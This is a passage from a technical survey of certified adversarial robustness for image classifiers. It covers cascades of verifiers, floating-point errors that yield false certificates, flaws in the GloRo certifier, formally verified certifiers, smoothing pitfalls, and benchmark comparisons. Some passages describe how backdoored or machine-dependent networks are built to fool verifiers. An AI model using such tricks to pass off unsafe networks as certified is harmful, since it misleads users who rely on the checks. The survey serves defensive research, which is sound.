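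Adding steps does not always save time. At radius 0.25 on network A, the stepwise relaxation took 206 minutes per image, while the full relaxation took 156. The two looser steps took about 84 minutes per image and certified only 22% of the images, so the rest still needed the full relaxation. The paper's table nevertheless lists the stepwise result as a 32% speedup.

Running an attack between the two stages would have helped more. At radius 0.1, PGD found adversarial examples for 12% of the images on network B. These images made up two thirds of the 18% that went on to the semidefinite stage. No sound method could have certified them, so removing them first would have reduced the average time from 59 minutes to about 20, plus the time for the attack, without losing any certificates.

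The evidence is also narrow. The networks are tiny by current standards, and every certified accuracy in the main comparisons is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a sample of about 50 images. The introduction puts the ceiling on network A's robust accuracy at radius 0.25 at 48%, but the attack success rate in the appendix implies 42%. The baseline is also slow. The mixed-integer solver in the first table gave exact answers in a few seconds per image on average, though on other networks. CRV's principle holds for any set of sound verifiers, but these experiments do not show how much time it would save with current ones.

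### Cheaper approval for smoothing

Smoothing can use a similar arrangement, with a quick test before the thousands of noisy passes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the prediction if the network's score for it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the system runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images representative of the inputs expected in use. An approval is false if the system accepts a prediction that a perturbation has changed. In the experiments, the threshold limits false approvals to an average of 5% of future inputs.

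On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, this test approved 56.11% of images with 51 passes each, including the 50 that choose the label. Full smoothing certified 70.06% with 2,000 passes each. When the system ran full smoothing on the images that the test rejected, it approved 72.35% and averaged 829 passes, fewer than full smoothing alone by a factor of 2.41.

The combined system approves more images than smoothing can certify because it approves some without a proof. A cascade is sound only if every stage that can approve an input is sound, so running the full certificate on the rejected images does not correct mistakes among the approved ones. The paper therefore recommends the method for uses that can tolerate a bounded error rate, such as auditing large data sets.

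The saving shrinks as the radius grows. At radius 0.5, the quick test approved only 29.01% of images. If the other 71% went on to full smoothing, the average would be about 1,435 passes per image, a saving of little more than a quarter.

After a single calibration for the whole deployment, *RRISE* replaces sampling with one pass through a second network, the surrogate. Methods of this kind usually assume that the surrogate and the smoothed classifier favour the same class. *RRISE* makes this a condition that the system can check at run time.

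### Why a cascade of classifiers is different

In a cascade of classifiers, each stage is a different network with its own sound verifier. The system returns the label from the first network whose verifier certifies it. If no verifier succeeds, the system returns the last network's label without a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* proves that the resulting certificate is unsound, although the cascade appears to combine the strengths of several networks.

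Suppose inputs are single numbers and ε is 1. Network 1 returns B for inputs above 0 and A otherwise. Network 2 returns A for inputs below 3 and B otherwise. At x = 0.5, network 1 returns B, but x is only 0.5 from that network's boundary, which is too close for a certificate. Network 2 returns A, and x is 2.5 from its boundary, so the cascade returns A with a certificate.

Now an attacker moves the input from 0.5 to 1.2, a change of 0.7. Network 1 still returns B, but the input is now far enough from that network's boundary, at a distance of 1.2, to get a certificate. The cascade therefore returns B with a certificate. Each network's certificate is correct, yet the cascade's label has changed within the certified radius. The certificate at 0.5 proves that network 2 keeps its label, but not that the cascade will keep using network 2.

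A cascade of checkers avoids this problem because it has only one network. Different checkers may finish first on different inputs, but every certificate concerns the same function.

The flaw also appears in practice. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* attacks cascades of two to seven networks published by Wong and colleagues. The attack searches for a nearby input at which the earlier networks can no longer certify their predictions and the cascade returns a different label from another network. On one MNIST cascade at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the supposed certified accuracy was 96.33%. The attack succeeded on 88.71% of the images counted as certified and accurate, and reduced accuracy to 11.17%. The best single network in that cascade had a sound certified accuracy of 95.54%.

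The attack did less damage on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded on 3% to 18% of the supposedly certified images. The paper says that accuracy under attack was almost always below the certified accuracy of the best single network, but its table shows this in only seven of 15 cases, all on MNIST. In the other eight, the cascade might be more robust than its best member, but its certificates cannot establish that.

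Weighted voting is a sound alternative. Every network votes, and the system certifies the winning label only if its certified votes outweigh all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. Networks with certificates cannot change their votes within the ball, so this condition covers the worst case, in which every uncertified vote goes to the strongest rival. With three equal votes, two certified votes for A are enough. In an idealised example from the paper, three networks with 50% certified accuracy each reach 75% together, because exactly two of them certify the correct label on each of those images. Such gains were difficult to achieve on real data in the paper's experiments, and voting may require running every network and its verifier.

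A system that falls back on a second classifier is also a cascade of classifiers. Suppose the main network certifies "stop sign" at one input. At a nearby input, it still predicts "stop sign" but gets no certificate, and the fallback model returns "speed limit". The main network's certificate remains correct, but the system's output has changed. A guarantee for the whole system must also cover the switch to the fallback.

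## When a certificate is wrong: arithmetic, code and sampling errors

A certificate can be false even when the theorem behind it is correct, because of rounding, a programming error or faulty random numbers. The soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers use floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. Single precision (float32), the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, double precision (float64) keeps 53, and half precision (float16) keeps 11.

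The size of a rounding error depends on the precision and on the order of operations. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. Double precision gives 1 in both orders. Parallel hardware splits long sums among many processors, and the order of the additions can change from run to run, so the same network can return slightly different logits for the same input.

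Rounding affects both the checker's calculations and the network's. A checker that computes with exact fractions avoids only the first error, because its proof still applies to an ideal network without rounding, not to the program that runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the ideal network, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed one.

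### False proofs from working verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced false certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD and tested five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. For each, they report pairs of images that show a certificate is false. MIPVerify certified the network as robust at the first image, which is a natural image with its brightness adjusted. The second image lies inside the first one's ℓ∞ ball, but the network gave it a different label when run.

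Such pairs exist because the worst-case margin over the ball changes continuously as an image gets darker. If the margin is positive at full brightness and negative at some lower brightness, it must be barely above zero, say 0.0000001, at some brightness in between. At that brightness the ideal network is robust, but rounding can move the logits by more than the margin.

A natural image is unlikely to have a worst-case margin this close to zero, so false certificates of this kind should rarely occur by accident. An attacker who can submit any image can choose the brightness that produces a false certificate. When Jia and Rinard also let the attacker choose the network, they could obtain false certificates from CROWN too. They conclude that adjusting a verifier's tolerances cannot solve the problem. A verifier has to account for the arithmetic of the deployed network, or the network has to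 use whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order.

Zombori and colleagues exploited the other source of error, the verifier's own arithmetic. The networks they attacked contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, yet a complete verifier declared them robust. According to Szász and colleagues, the attack relies on numerical errors in the mixed-integer solver and does not affect sound verifiers based on bound propagation. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Jin and colleagues showed that rounding can push a computed certified radius above its true value, and found adversarial examples at distances between the two.

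### Networks whose behaviour depends on the machine

Szász and colleagues build networks that behave well in theory but badly on a chosen machine. For example, a network could add the constants from the sum above, 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, then classify normally if the result is 1 and swap the labels if it is 0. The result is always 1 in exact arithmetic, but it is 0 when the deployed network adds the constants from left to right in single precision.

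Interval arithmetic can miss this even if it rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. If the verifier adds from left to right, it places 2²⁴ + 1 between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, so it places the switch between 0 and 2, which covers both cases. If it adds the two large constants first, it gets exactly 1 and misses the deployed value. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is guaranteed to bound the deployed result only when the verifier knows an order of operations that produces the extreme value. They tested several well-known verifiers on their networks, and all failed to bound the deployed output.

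To carry out this attack, someone must supply the network and know enough about the machine that will run it. The attack is therefore less of a threat to a team that trains its own network than to one that downloads a network and relies on a verifier to show that it is safe.

### Bounding a norm from below or from above

The Lipschitz certificate needs an upper bound on the spectral norm of each layer's matrix M, which is the largest factor by which M lengthens any vector. Power iteration repeatedly replaces a vector v with MᵀMv and returns ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which M lengthens v, so it approaches the norm from below.

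Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and takes the 2ⁿ-th root. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so every result is an upper bound. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the rest.

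The matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has spectral norm (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.61803, and MᵀM has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Power iteration from (1, 0) produces (1, 1), (2, 3) and (5, 8). The successive Gram matrices have Frobenius norms √7, √47 and √2207.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00000 | 1.73205 |
| 1 | 1.58114 | 1.62658 |
| 2 | 1.61722 | 1.61813 |
| 3 | 1.61802 | 1.61803 |

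Stopping power iteration after one step underestimates the norm by 2.3%. If ten layers have the same error, the product of their constants is about 21% too small and every certified radius is 26% larger than the proof supports. The error can be larger still if the starting vector v points exactly in the direction that M shrinks most, because every step then returns 0.618 in exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding usually adds a small component in the direction that M stretches most, but no theorem guarantees that the estimate is accurate by the time the program stops.

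### Three flaws in the GloRo certifier

The program that Leino and colleagues published with GloRo uses power iteration. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray report three further ways to obtain false certificates from this program.

The first is a bug in the power iteration. After each step, the program divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are small, the length can be much less than 10⁻⁹, so the division leaves the vector too short and the program underestimates the norm. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, it returned 0.0000094.

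To exploit the bug, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.45%. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the product of the two layers' true constants unchanged. The GloRo program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test inputs. An attacker could publish such a network, and users who checked it with the GloRo program would believe it was robust.

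The second flaw occurs when classes tie for the highest logit. To compute the score of the abstain class ⊥, the program should compare the winning class with all the others, but it skips any class tied with the winner. If cat and dog both score 4.1 and truck scores −2.0, the program compares cat only with truck. For a 1-Lipschitz network it would certify "cat" up to a radius of 6.1/√2 ≈ 4.3, although the true margin is zero. If all logits are equal, no class is left to compare, and the program certifies the output at any radius. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs with all-zero outputs for networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

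The third flaw comes from floating-point arithmetic itself. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest normal single-precision number, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it would certify every input as robust. Tobler and colleagues reported the first two flaws to the developers as bugs, but fixing the third requires different arithmetic.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

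Their own certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks whether code meets its specification. For each network, the certifier first computes a constant for every pair of classes. This constant is the product of the Gram bounds for all layers except the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. For each output, the certifier then checks whether the top logit exceeds every other logit by more than ε times the constant for that pair.

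All calculations use exact fractions. These would soon become enormous, so the program rescales each Gram matrix, cuts its entries to 16 decimal places, and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots by Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. For √2, starting from 2, this gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422. The results are always slightly too large, which can make a certified radius smaller but never larger.

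Dafny proves that whenever the second stage returns "certified", every input that produces this output is robust at ε. The proof takes some standard mathematics as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about norms that Gram iteration relies on. It covers fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms and assumes that the network computes with real numbers.

The table gives percentages of the 10,000 test inputs. The unverified column comes from the GloRo program on the same networks.

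| Data | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified | Certified, unverified | Certified accuracy | Time to compute constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.74 | 95.76 | 95.40 | 17 min |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1 | 83.65 | 83.70 | 79.54 | 20 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 46.12 | 46.42 | 35.95 | 19 h |

Certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing text, regardless of the network's size. The verified program certifies almost as many inputs as the unverified one, so it loses little precision. Because the two agree so closely, comparing them on honestly trained networks would not have exposed the GloRo flaws, which appear only with unusual weights or inputs.

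The restriction to simple networks lowers certified accuracy far more. At the same radius on CIFAR-10, the LiResNet trained with generated images reached more than twice the certified accuracy in the table. Tobler and colleagues suggest that fully connected ReLU networks may lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on this data.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

Assuming real arithmetic can lead to false certificates. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray searched for such certificates from the Dafny program and found them for all three networks. A global Lipschitz constant usually overstates how quickly the margin falls, but this slack did not always absorb rounding errors.

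A short calculation shows why it does not. Suppose the certifier assumes that the margin can fall at a rate K per unit of distance, while the true rate is s. An input certified at ε has a margin above Kε, so the true margin at distance ε is still above (K − s)ε. A total rounding error of η can change the label only if η is larger than this, so false certificates require

ε < η/(K − s).

If η is 0.000001 and K − s is 0.5, false certificates can occur only at radii below 0.000002. Half precision rounds 8,192 times more coarsely than single precision, which raises the limit to about 0.016. This agrees with Murray, who found false certificates in half, single and double precision. Their radii were meaningful in half precision, too small to matter in practice in single precision, and smaller still in double precision.

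Murray's corrected certificate subtracts an allowance for rounding from the margin. For every rival class, it requires

M − K · ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0,

where M is the gap between the two logits that the network actually computed and K is the Lipschitz constant for that gap. E_centre bounds the difference between the computed gap and the ideal one at the received input. K · ε bounds the fall in the ideal gap on the way to any other input in the ball. E_ball bounds the difference between ideal and computed gaps there. The detour through ideal arithmetic is necessary because a network that rounds has no useful Lipschitz constant of its own. Its output can jump when an input changes in the last digit.

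The program computes the allowances layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds its own rounding errors. The program also checks that no number in the network can exceed the largest value the format can store, because the error bounds would otherwise fail. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, with properties of spectral norms as the only axioms. ChatGPT and Claude Code helped produce the proofs, and Murray audited the definitions and main theorems by hand.

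The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, for Tobler and colleagues' networks at the same radii. In the last column, the certifier also runs the network in double precision and uses the measurements to tighten the allowances. Murray intends this version for testing before deployment.

| Data | Real arithmetic assumed | Single precision | Single precision, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
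| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the margin that a certificate needs grows with ε. The input vector's length is typically 207 times ε for the CIFAR-10 network, but only 35 times ε for a network that classifies handwritten letters and digits, whose certified accuracy falls from 75.37% to 74.54%.

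The corrected check certifies the same inputs in double precision as the check that ignores rounding, but it certifies none in half precision. A sum of n products can have a rounding error of up to (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that factor is 0.02% in single precision and about 350% in half precision. The actual errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. Many accelerators multiply in half precision and add in single precision, and Murray expects that modelling this would make certificates possible.

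The corrected check takes a few milliseconds per input. Its error bound holds for any order of addition, so a network with constants such as 2²⁴ gets a huge error allowance and no certificate. The theory does not cover hardware that departs from standard floating-point rules. Most other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, assume real arithmetic, while PyRAT accounts for rounding only in its own calculations. One version of DeepPoly also allows for rounding in the network, but on the CIFAR-10 network this reduced certified accuracy from 41.26% to 3.00% in single precision, even under a calculation that favoured DeepPoly.

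### Rounded noise and bad random numbers

Randomized smoothing has a different weakness. Its theorem assumes that the noisy copies of the two inputs it compares can take all the same values. This may not be true in floating point, and in 2022 Voráček and Hein showed that rounding can produce false smoothing certificates.

A simple example uses a single input value, σ = 0.3 and single-precision arithmetic. The base classifier returns A if its input is a whole multiple of 2⁻²⁴ and B otherwise. At x = 1, adding the noise always gives such a multiple, because single-precision numbers of this size have no finer digits. Class A therefore gets every vote, and 100,000 votes certify a radius of 3.8σ ≈ 1.14. At x = 0, the noisy copy is the noise itself, and small numbers keep finer digits. If the generator fills in all those digits, B gets about 65% of the votes, so the label changes at a distance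 of 1, inside the certified radius.

No ordinary network depends on the last binary digit of its input, but one designed maliciously could. Putting the inputs and the noise on the same fixed grid prevents this. For example, a system can measure brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255 and round the noise to sixteenths of a step, so that adding them needs no further rounding. Since the input x is on the grid, rounding the noise and adding it to x gives the same result as adding exact noise and rounding the sum. The system therefore smooths a classifier that rounds its input first, and the theorem applies to that classifier for every altered image on the grid.

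The theorem also depends on the random numbers. If a generator produces noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 and the radius formula uses 0.5, every radius is 11% too large. Repeated noise is harder to notice. Suppose 100 processes each draw 1,000 noisy copies, but all start from the same seed (the number that determines a generator's output). The system counts 100,000 votes but has only 1,000 independent ones. If all votes agree and σ = 0.5, it reports a radius of 1.91 when the independent votes support only 1.23.

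The error probability α holds only if the noise is independent of the input. An attacker who can predict the noise can search for an input whose noisy copies agree on a label, even if most other noise would give a different one. Random number generators made for simulation are often predictable from their past output. If attacks are expected, the system should therefore draw its noise from a cryptographic generator after the input arrives.

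### Checks to run before trusting a certifier

A formal proof of the whole system is rarely available, but a few tests catch most of the faults described above.

- Attack the certified inputs at the certified radius. For a deterministic certifier, one success proves that something is wrong. If 1% of certificates are false and the attack finds half of the adversarial examples, testing 1,000 certified inputs misses them all less than 1% of the time.
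- Halve the weights of one layer and double those of the next, leaving the function unchanged. The certificates should stay almost the same. This test exposes the first GloRo flaw.
- Pass artificial logits straight to the certification code, including all zeros, a tie between the top two classes, infinity and "not a number", the value that floating point returns for undefined results. Every comparison with "not a number" is false. Code that refuses a certificate when the margin is too small will therefore let this value through, while code that grants one only when the margin is large enough will not.
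- Compare the spectral norms from power iteration with upper bounds from Gram iteration, and use the upper bounds in certificates. Murray's double-precision version, which tracks its own rounding errors, took 19.5 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 19 hours for exact fractions.
- Run the network in single and double precision on the same inputs and record the largest difference in the margins. Any certificate whose spare margin is not well above that difference needs the corrected check. The measurement alone is not a bound, because rounding may be worse elsewhere in the ball.
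- For smoothing, store a sample of the noise, measure its standard deviation, and confirm that no two processes or batches produce the same values.
- Certify the network in the form in which it will run. Converting weights to half precision or to whole numbers creates a different network, whose Lipschitz constants have to be computed again. A new graphics card, library version or batch size can change the order of addition, so the attack and precision tests should run again on the deployed system after each such change.

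## Comparing the approaches in accuracy and cost

A sound certifier is of little use if it certifies few inputs or if its network mislabels many. The table gives each family's best results at the usual radii, in per cent. "Bounds" means networks trained with bounds in the loss and checked with a complete verifier. Where a smoothing result exists only for a larger radius, or has no matching clean accuracy, the table uses its certified accuracy as a lower limit (≥) for the missing figure. A dash marks a detail not listed here.

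| Data and radius | Family | Method | Extra images | Parameters | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Bounds | AD-CERT | none | – | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Smoothing | SmoothAdv | yes | – | ≥ 68.2 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Bounds | MTL-IBP | none | over 10 million | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Smoothing | Adaptive smoothing | – | – | 39.9 | 14.6 |
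| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | Lipschitz | LipNeXt | none | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | Lipschitz | LipNeXt | generated | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | Smoothing | Gaussian training, σ = 0.25 | none | – | 81.3 | ≥ 66.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | Lipschitz | AOL | none | 136 million | 71.6 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | Lipschitz | LipNeXt | generated | 512 million | 92.7 | 55.8 |
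| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | Smoothing | Consistency training | none | – | ≥ 57.5 | ≥ 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | Smoothing | Diffusion denoising | yes | – | ≥ 65.5 | ≥ 65.5 |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | Bounds | MTL-IBP | none | over 10 million | 39.8 | 30.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | Lipschitz | LipNeXt | none | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | Lipschitz | LipNeXt | none | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 |
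| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | Smoothing | Diffusion denoising | yes | 305 million plus denoiser | ≥ 71.1 | ≥ 71.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | Lipschitz | LipNeXt | none | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | Smoothing | Diffusion denoising | yes | 305 million plus denoiser | ≥ 54.3 | 54.3 |

The LipNeXt figures come from Hu and colleagues, the MTL-IBP figures from Kaulen and colleagues, and the adaptive smoothing figures from a comparison by Mao and colleagues.

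### Which rows can be compared

Rows with the same data, norm and radius report the same quantity, but extra images can change which method ranks first. At ℓ∞ 2/255, SmoothAdv leads AD-CERT by three points with additional data. Mao and colleagues compared their networks with adaptive smoothing, which reached 52.0% at this radius, and concluded that deterministic methods dominate in the ℓ∞ norm. Their conclusion holds at 8/255, but the SmoothAdv result contradicts it at 2/255 if additional data is allowed.

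On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images than any Lipschitz network. Hu and colleagues chose radius 1 because it is common in work on smoothing, but their results table includes no smoothed classifier. At that radius, diffusion denoising certifies more than twice as many images as the largest LipNeXt. Additional data explains part of the lead, but probably not all, since the best smoothing result before diffusion denoising was already 44.6%. Smoothing results usually come from at most 1,000 test images because each certificate takes so long to compute.

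Rows in different norms can be compared only through the conversion described earlier. An ℓ2 ball of radius about 110.9/255 contains both the 2/255 ℓ∞ ball on CIFAR-10 and the 1/255 ℓ∞ ball on TinyImageNet. Because 108/255 is slightly smaller than that radius, a network's certified accuracy at 108/255 is an upper limit on the ℓ∞ certified accuracy this conversion can give. For LipNeXt, the limit is 18.0% on TinyImageNet, compared with 30.7% for MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 it is 55.8% even with generated images, compared with 65.1% for AD-CERT. A builder who needs ℓ∞ certificates will probably get lower certified accuracy by converting those of an ℓ2 network than by training for ℓ∞ directly.

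The 8/255 rows leave out ℓ∞-distance nets and SortNet, which neither Kaulen and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues tested. The omission could matter, because a 2021 paper on ℓ∞-distance nets claimed a gain larger than the gap between the best and worst IBP-based methods at 8/255. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) lists the claimed gain as 4.64 percentage points, and the gap in *CTBENCH* is 2.8 points.

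### The price of a proof

The next table uses results from Mao and colleagues to show what is given up for certification. It compares the same network, CNN7, under ordinary training, EDAC (a refinement of PGD training), and whichever certified training method had the highest certified accuracy (TAPS on MNIST, MTL-IBP elsewhere).

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary: clean | Adversarial: clean / under attack | Certified training: clean / under attack / certified |
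|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.58 / 98.95 | 99.16 / 98.58 / 98.52 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.51 / 95.02 | 98.56 / 94.66 / 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 89.18 / 72.42 | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.95 / 42.48 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.79 / 33.16 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |

On digit classification, making a network's robustness provable barely lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255, making the network resist attacks lowers clean accuracy by about two points, and making its robustness provable lowers it by another ten. At 8/255, these drops grow to 12 and 25 points.

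Better tuning can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the MTL-IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues cuts the loss relative to EDAC from 10.8 points to 7.0, although EDAC did not get the same tuning. The adversarially trained networks faced AutoAttack, while the certified ones faced PGD and a search by the verifier. Mao and colleagues consider this combination about as strong as AutoAttack.

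The Lipschitz results have no such matched comparison. When trained with generated images, LipNeXt reaches 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the ordinary CNN7. But it has up to 50 times as many parameters and was trained on many more images, so this does not show that a network can have ℓ2 certificates without losing clean accuracy.

### Fragile networks and loose bounds

Attack results help separate images on which the network is fragile from those on which the verifier's bounds are too loose. The table divides the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 into four groups that add up to 100%. The last two columns show how many images faster checks certify.

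| Training | Wrong label | Broken by attack | Undecided | Certified | By CROWN-IBP | By IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.3 | 16.3 | 72.4 | about 0 | – | – |
| IBP | 32.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| SABR | 22.1 | 12.3 | 2.0 | 63.6 | 44.8 | 12.1 |
| STAPS | 23.0 | 11.0 | 1.9 | 64.2 | 30.9 | 0.7 |
| MTL-IBP | 21.2 | 11.1 | 3.3 | 64.4 | 23.3 | 0.6 |

The main difficulty with the PGD network is proving its robustness. It labels nearly three quarters of the images correctly even under attack, but the verifier can certify almost none of them. The certified accuracy of about zero comes from only ten images, but it is consistent with the 1.2% certified accuracy of the CIFAR-10 distillation teacher.

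For the networks trained for certification, most of the shortfall comes from the networks rather than the verifier. Even a perfect verifier could certify at most 3.3% more images for MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues also compared two complete verifiers, MN-BaB and OVAL, which disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255.

An attack succeeds on nearly the same share of images for each of the certified methods. MTL-IBP certifies eight percentage points more images than IBP, mainly because it classifies eleven percentage points more images correctly.

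When the system has time only for a fast check, however, the network trained with IBP does better. Checking with IBP certifies 54.2% of images on that network but only 0.6% on the MTL-IBP network, so loose bounds again account for most of the missing certificates. MTL-IBP training also leaves the verifier more cases to resolve, since 1.5% to 3.4% of ReLUs are unstable, compared with 1.0% to 1.3% after IBP training.

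### What training costs

Certified training need not take longer than adversarial training. An IBP step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary training step, and a CROWN-IBP step that bounds the loss directly takes about four times as much. SABR and MTL-IBP add an attack, so each step takes as much computation as n + 2 ordinary steps, where n is the number of attack iterations. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues trained each network on one NVIDIA L4 graphics card. IBP took about 3 hours, PGD 8, MTL-IBP 10 and EDAC 36. Verifying the test set took longer than training, at 36 hours for IBP and 75 for MTL-IBP.

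Finding good settings takes far longer than one training run. Kaulen and colleagues did 300 runs for MTL-IBP at 2/255, which took 237 hours on an H100 card. Verifying the networks on the Pareto front took another 1,315 hours. On TinyImageNet, the search alone took 1,577 hours. To save time, they recommend shortening the verifier's time limit before reducing the number of runs. A shorter limit cut the 1,315 hours of verification to 208.

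Lipschitz networks avoid the computation that verification requires, but the large ones take a lot of computation to train. The LipNeXt with two billion parameters needs about 2.4 H100-hours per epoch on ImageNet, so 100 epochs would take about 240 H100-hours. Hu and colleagues used two machines with eight GPUs each. On ImageNet they trained separate networks for radius 36/255 and radius 1 because the radii are far apart, but on CIFAR-10 they tested the same network at all three radii. The weights of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt take up 4 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, compared with roughly 40 megabytes for CNN7 at 32 bits, which could make this LipNeXt too large for a small device.

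Smoothing with a published denoiser and classifier needs no training, but each certificate requires a lot of computation. At 110 seconds per ImageNet image, measured on a 2018 graphics card, about 8,000 certificates take 240 hours. Smoothing therefore suits a system that certifies few inputs, while the computation spent training a Lipschitz network is spread over every input it classifies.

### What each guarantee covers

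| | Bounds and a verifier | Lipschitz network | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of guarantee | deterministic | deterministic | probabilistic |
| Main norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Network | any that the verifier supports, though most need special training | special layers throughout | any base classifier |
| What the certificate covers | the network's label | the network's label | the majority vote |
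| Work per certificate | from two passes to many minutes | one pass | thousands of passes |

Bound propagation works poorly for large ℓ2 balls. Mao and colleagues point out that the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so the bounds become meaningless.

Hu and colleagues overstate the problem of false certificates in smoothing. They argue that even a rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering the rate takes many more noisy copies. But a far smaller error probability reduces the radius only slightly, as the example of the Bonferroni correction showed, and deterministic certificates can also be false when the proof does not account for rounding.

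LipNeXt is trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Rounding in the deployed network can invalidate a certificate, though rounding during training cannot, so a builder should run and certify the final network at higher precision.

### How much depends on the training seed

The random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Le and Cao tested how much the seed affects certified accuracy. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, varying only the seed within each group. They trained each network with ordinary cross-entropy until its test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for frost. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify the first 100 test images in the ℓ∞ norm, with a limit of five minutes per image.

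| Data | ε | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The clean accuracy of the MNIST networks varied by only 0.057 points. Le and Cao compare the spread in certified accuracy with the largest gains claimed in 11 papers, which range from 2 to 10 points and are reported without confidence intervals. They conclude that such gains are unconvincing.

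The experiment does not support that conclusion, because those papers propose methods for improving certified robustness, and these networks were not trained that way. Mao and colleagues repeated certified training with three seeds per method, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy was at most 0.68 points, less than a fortieth of the largest spread on MNIST.

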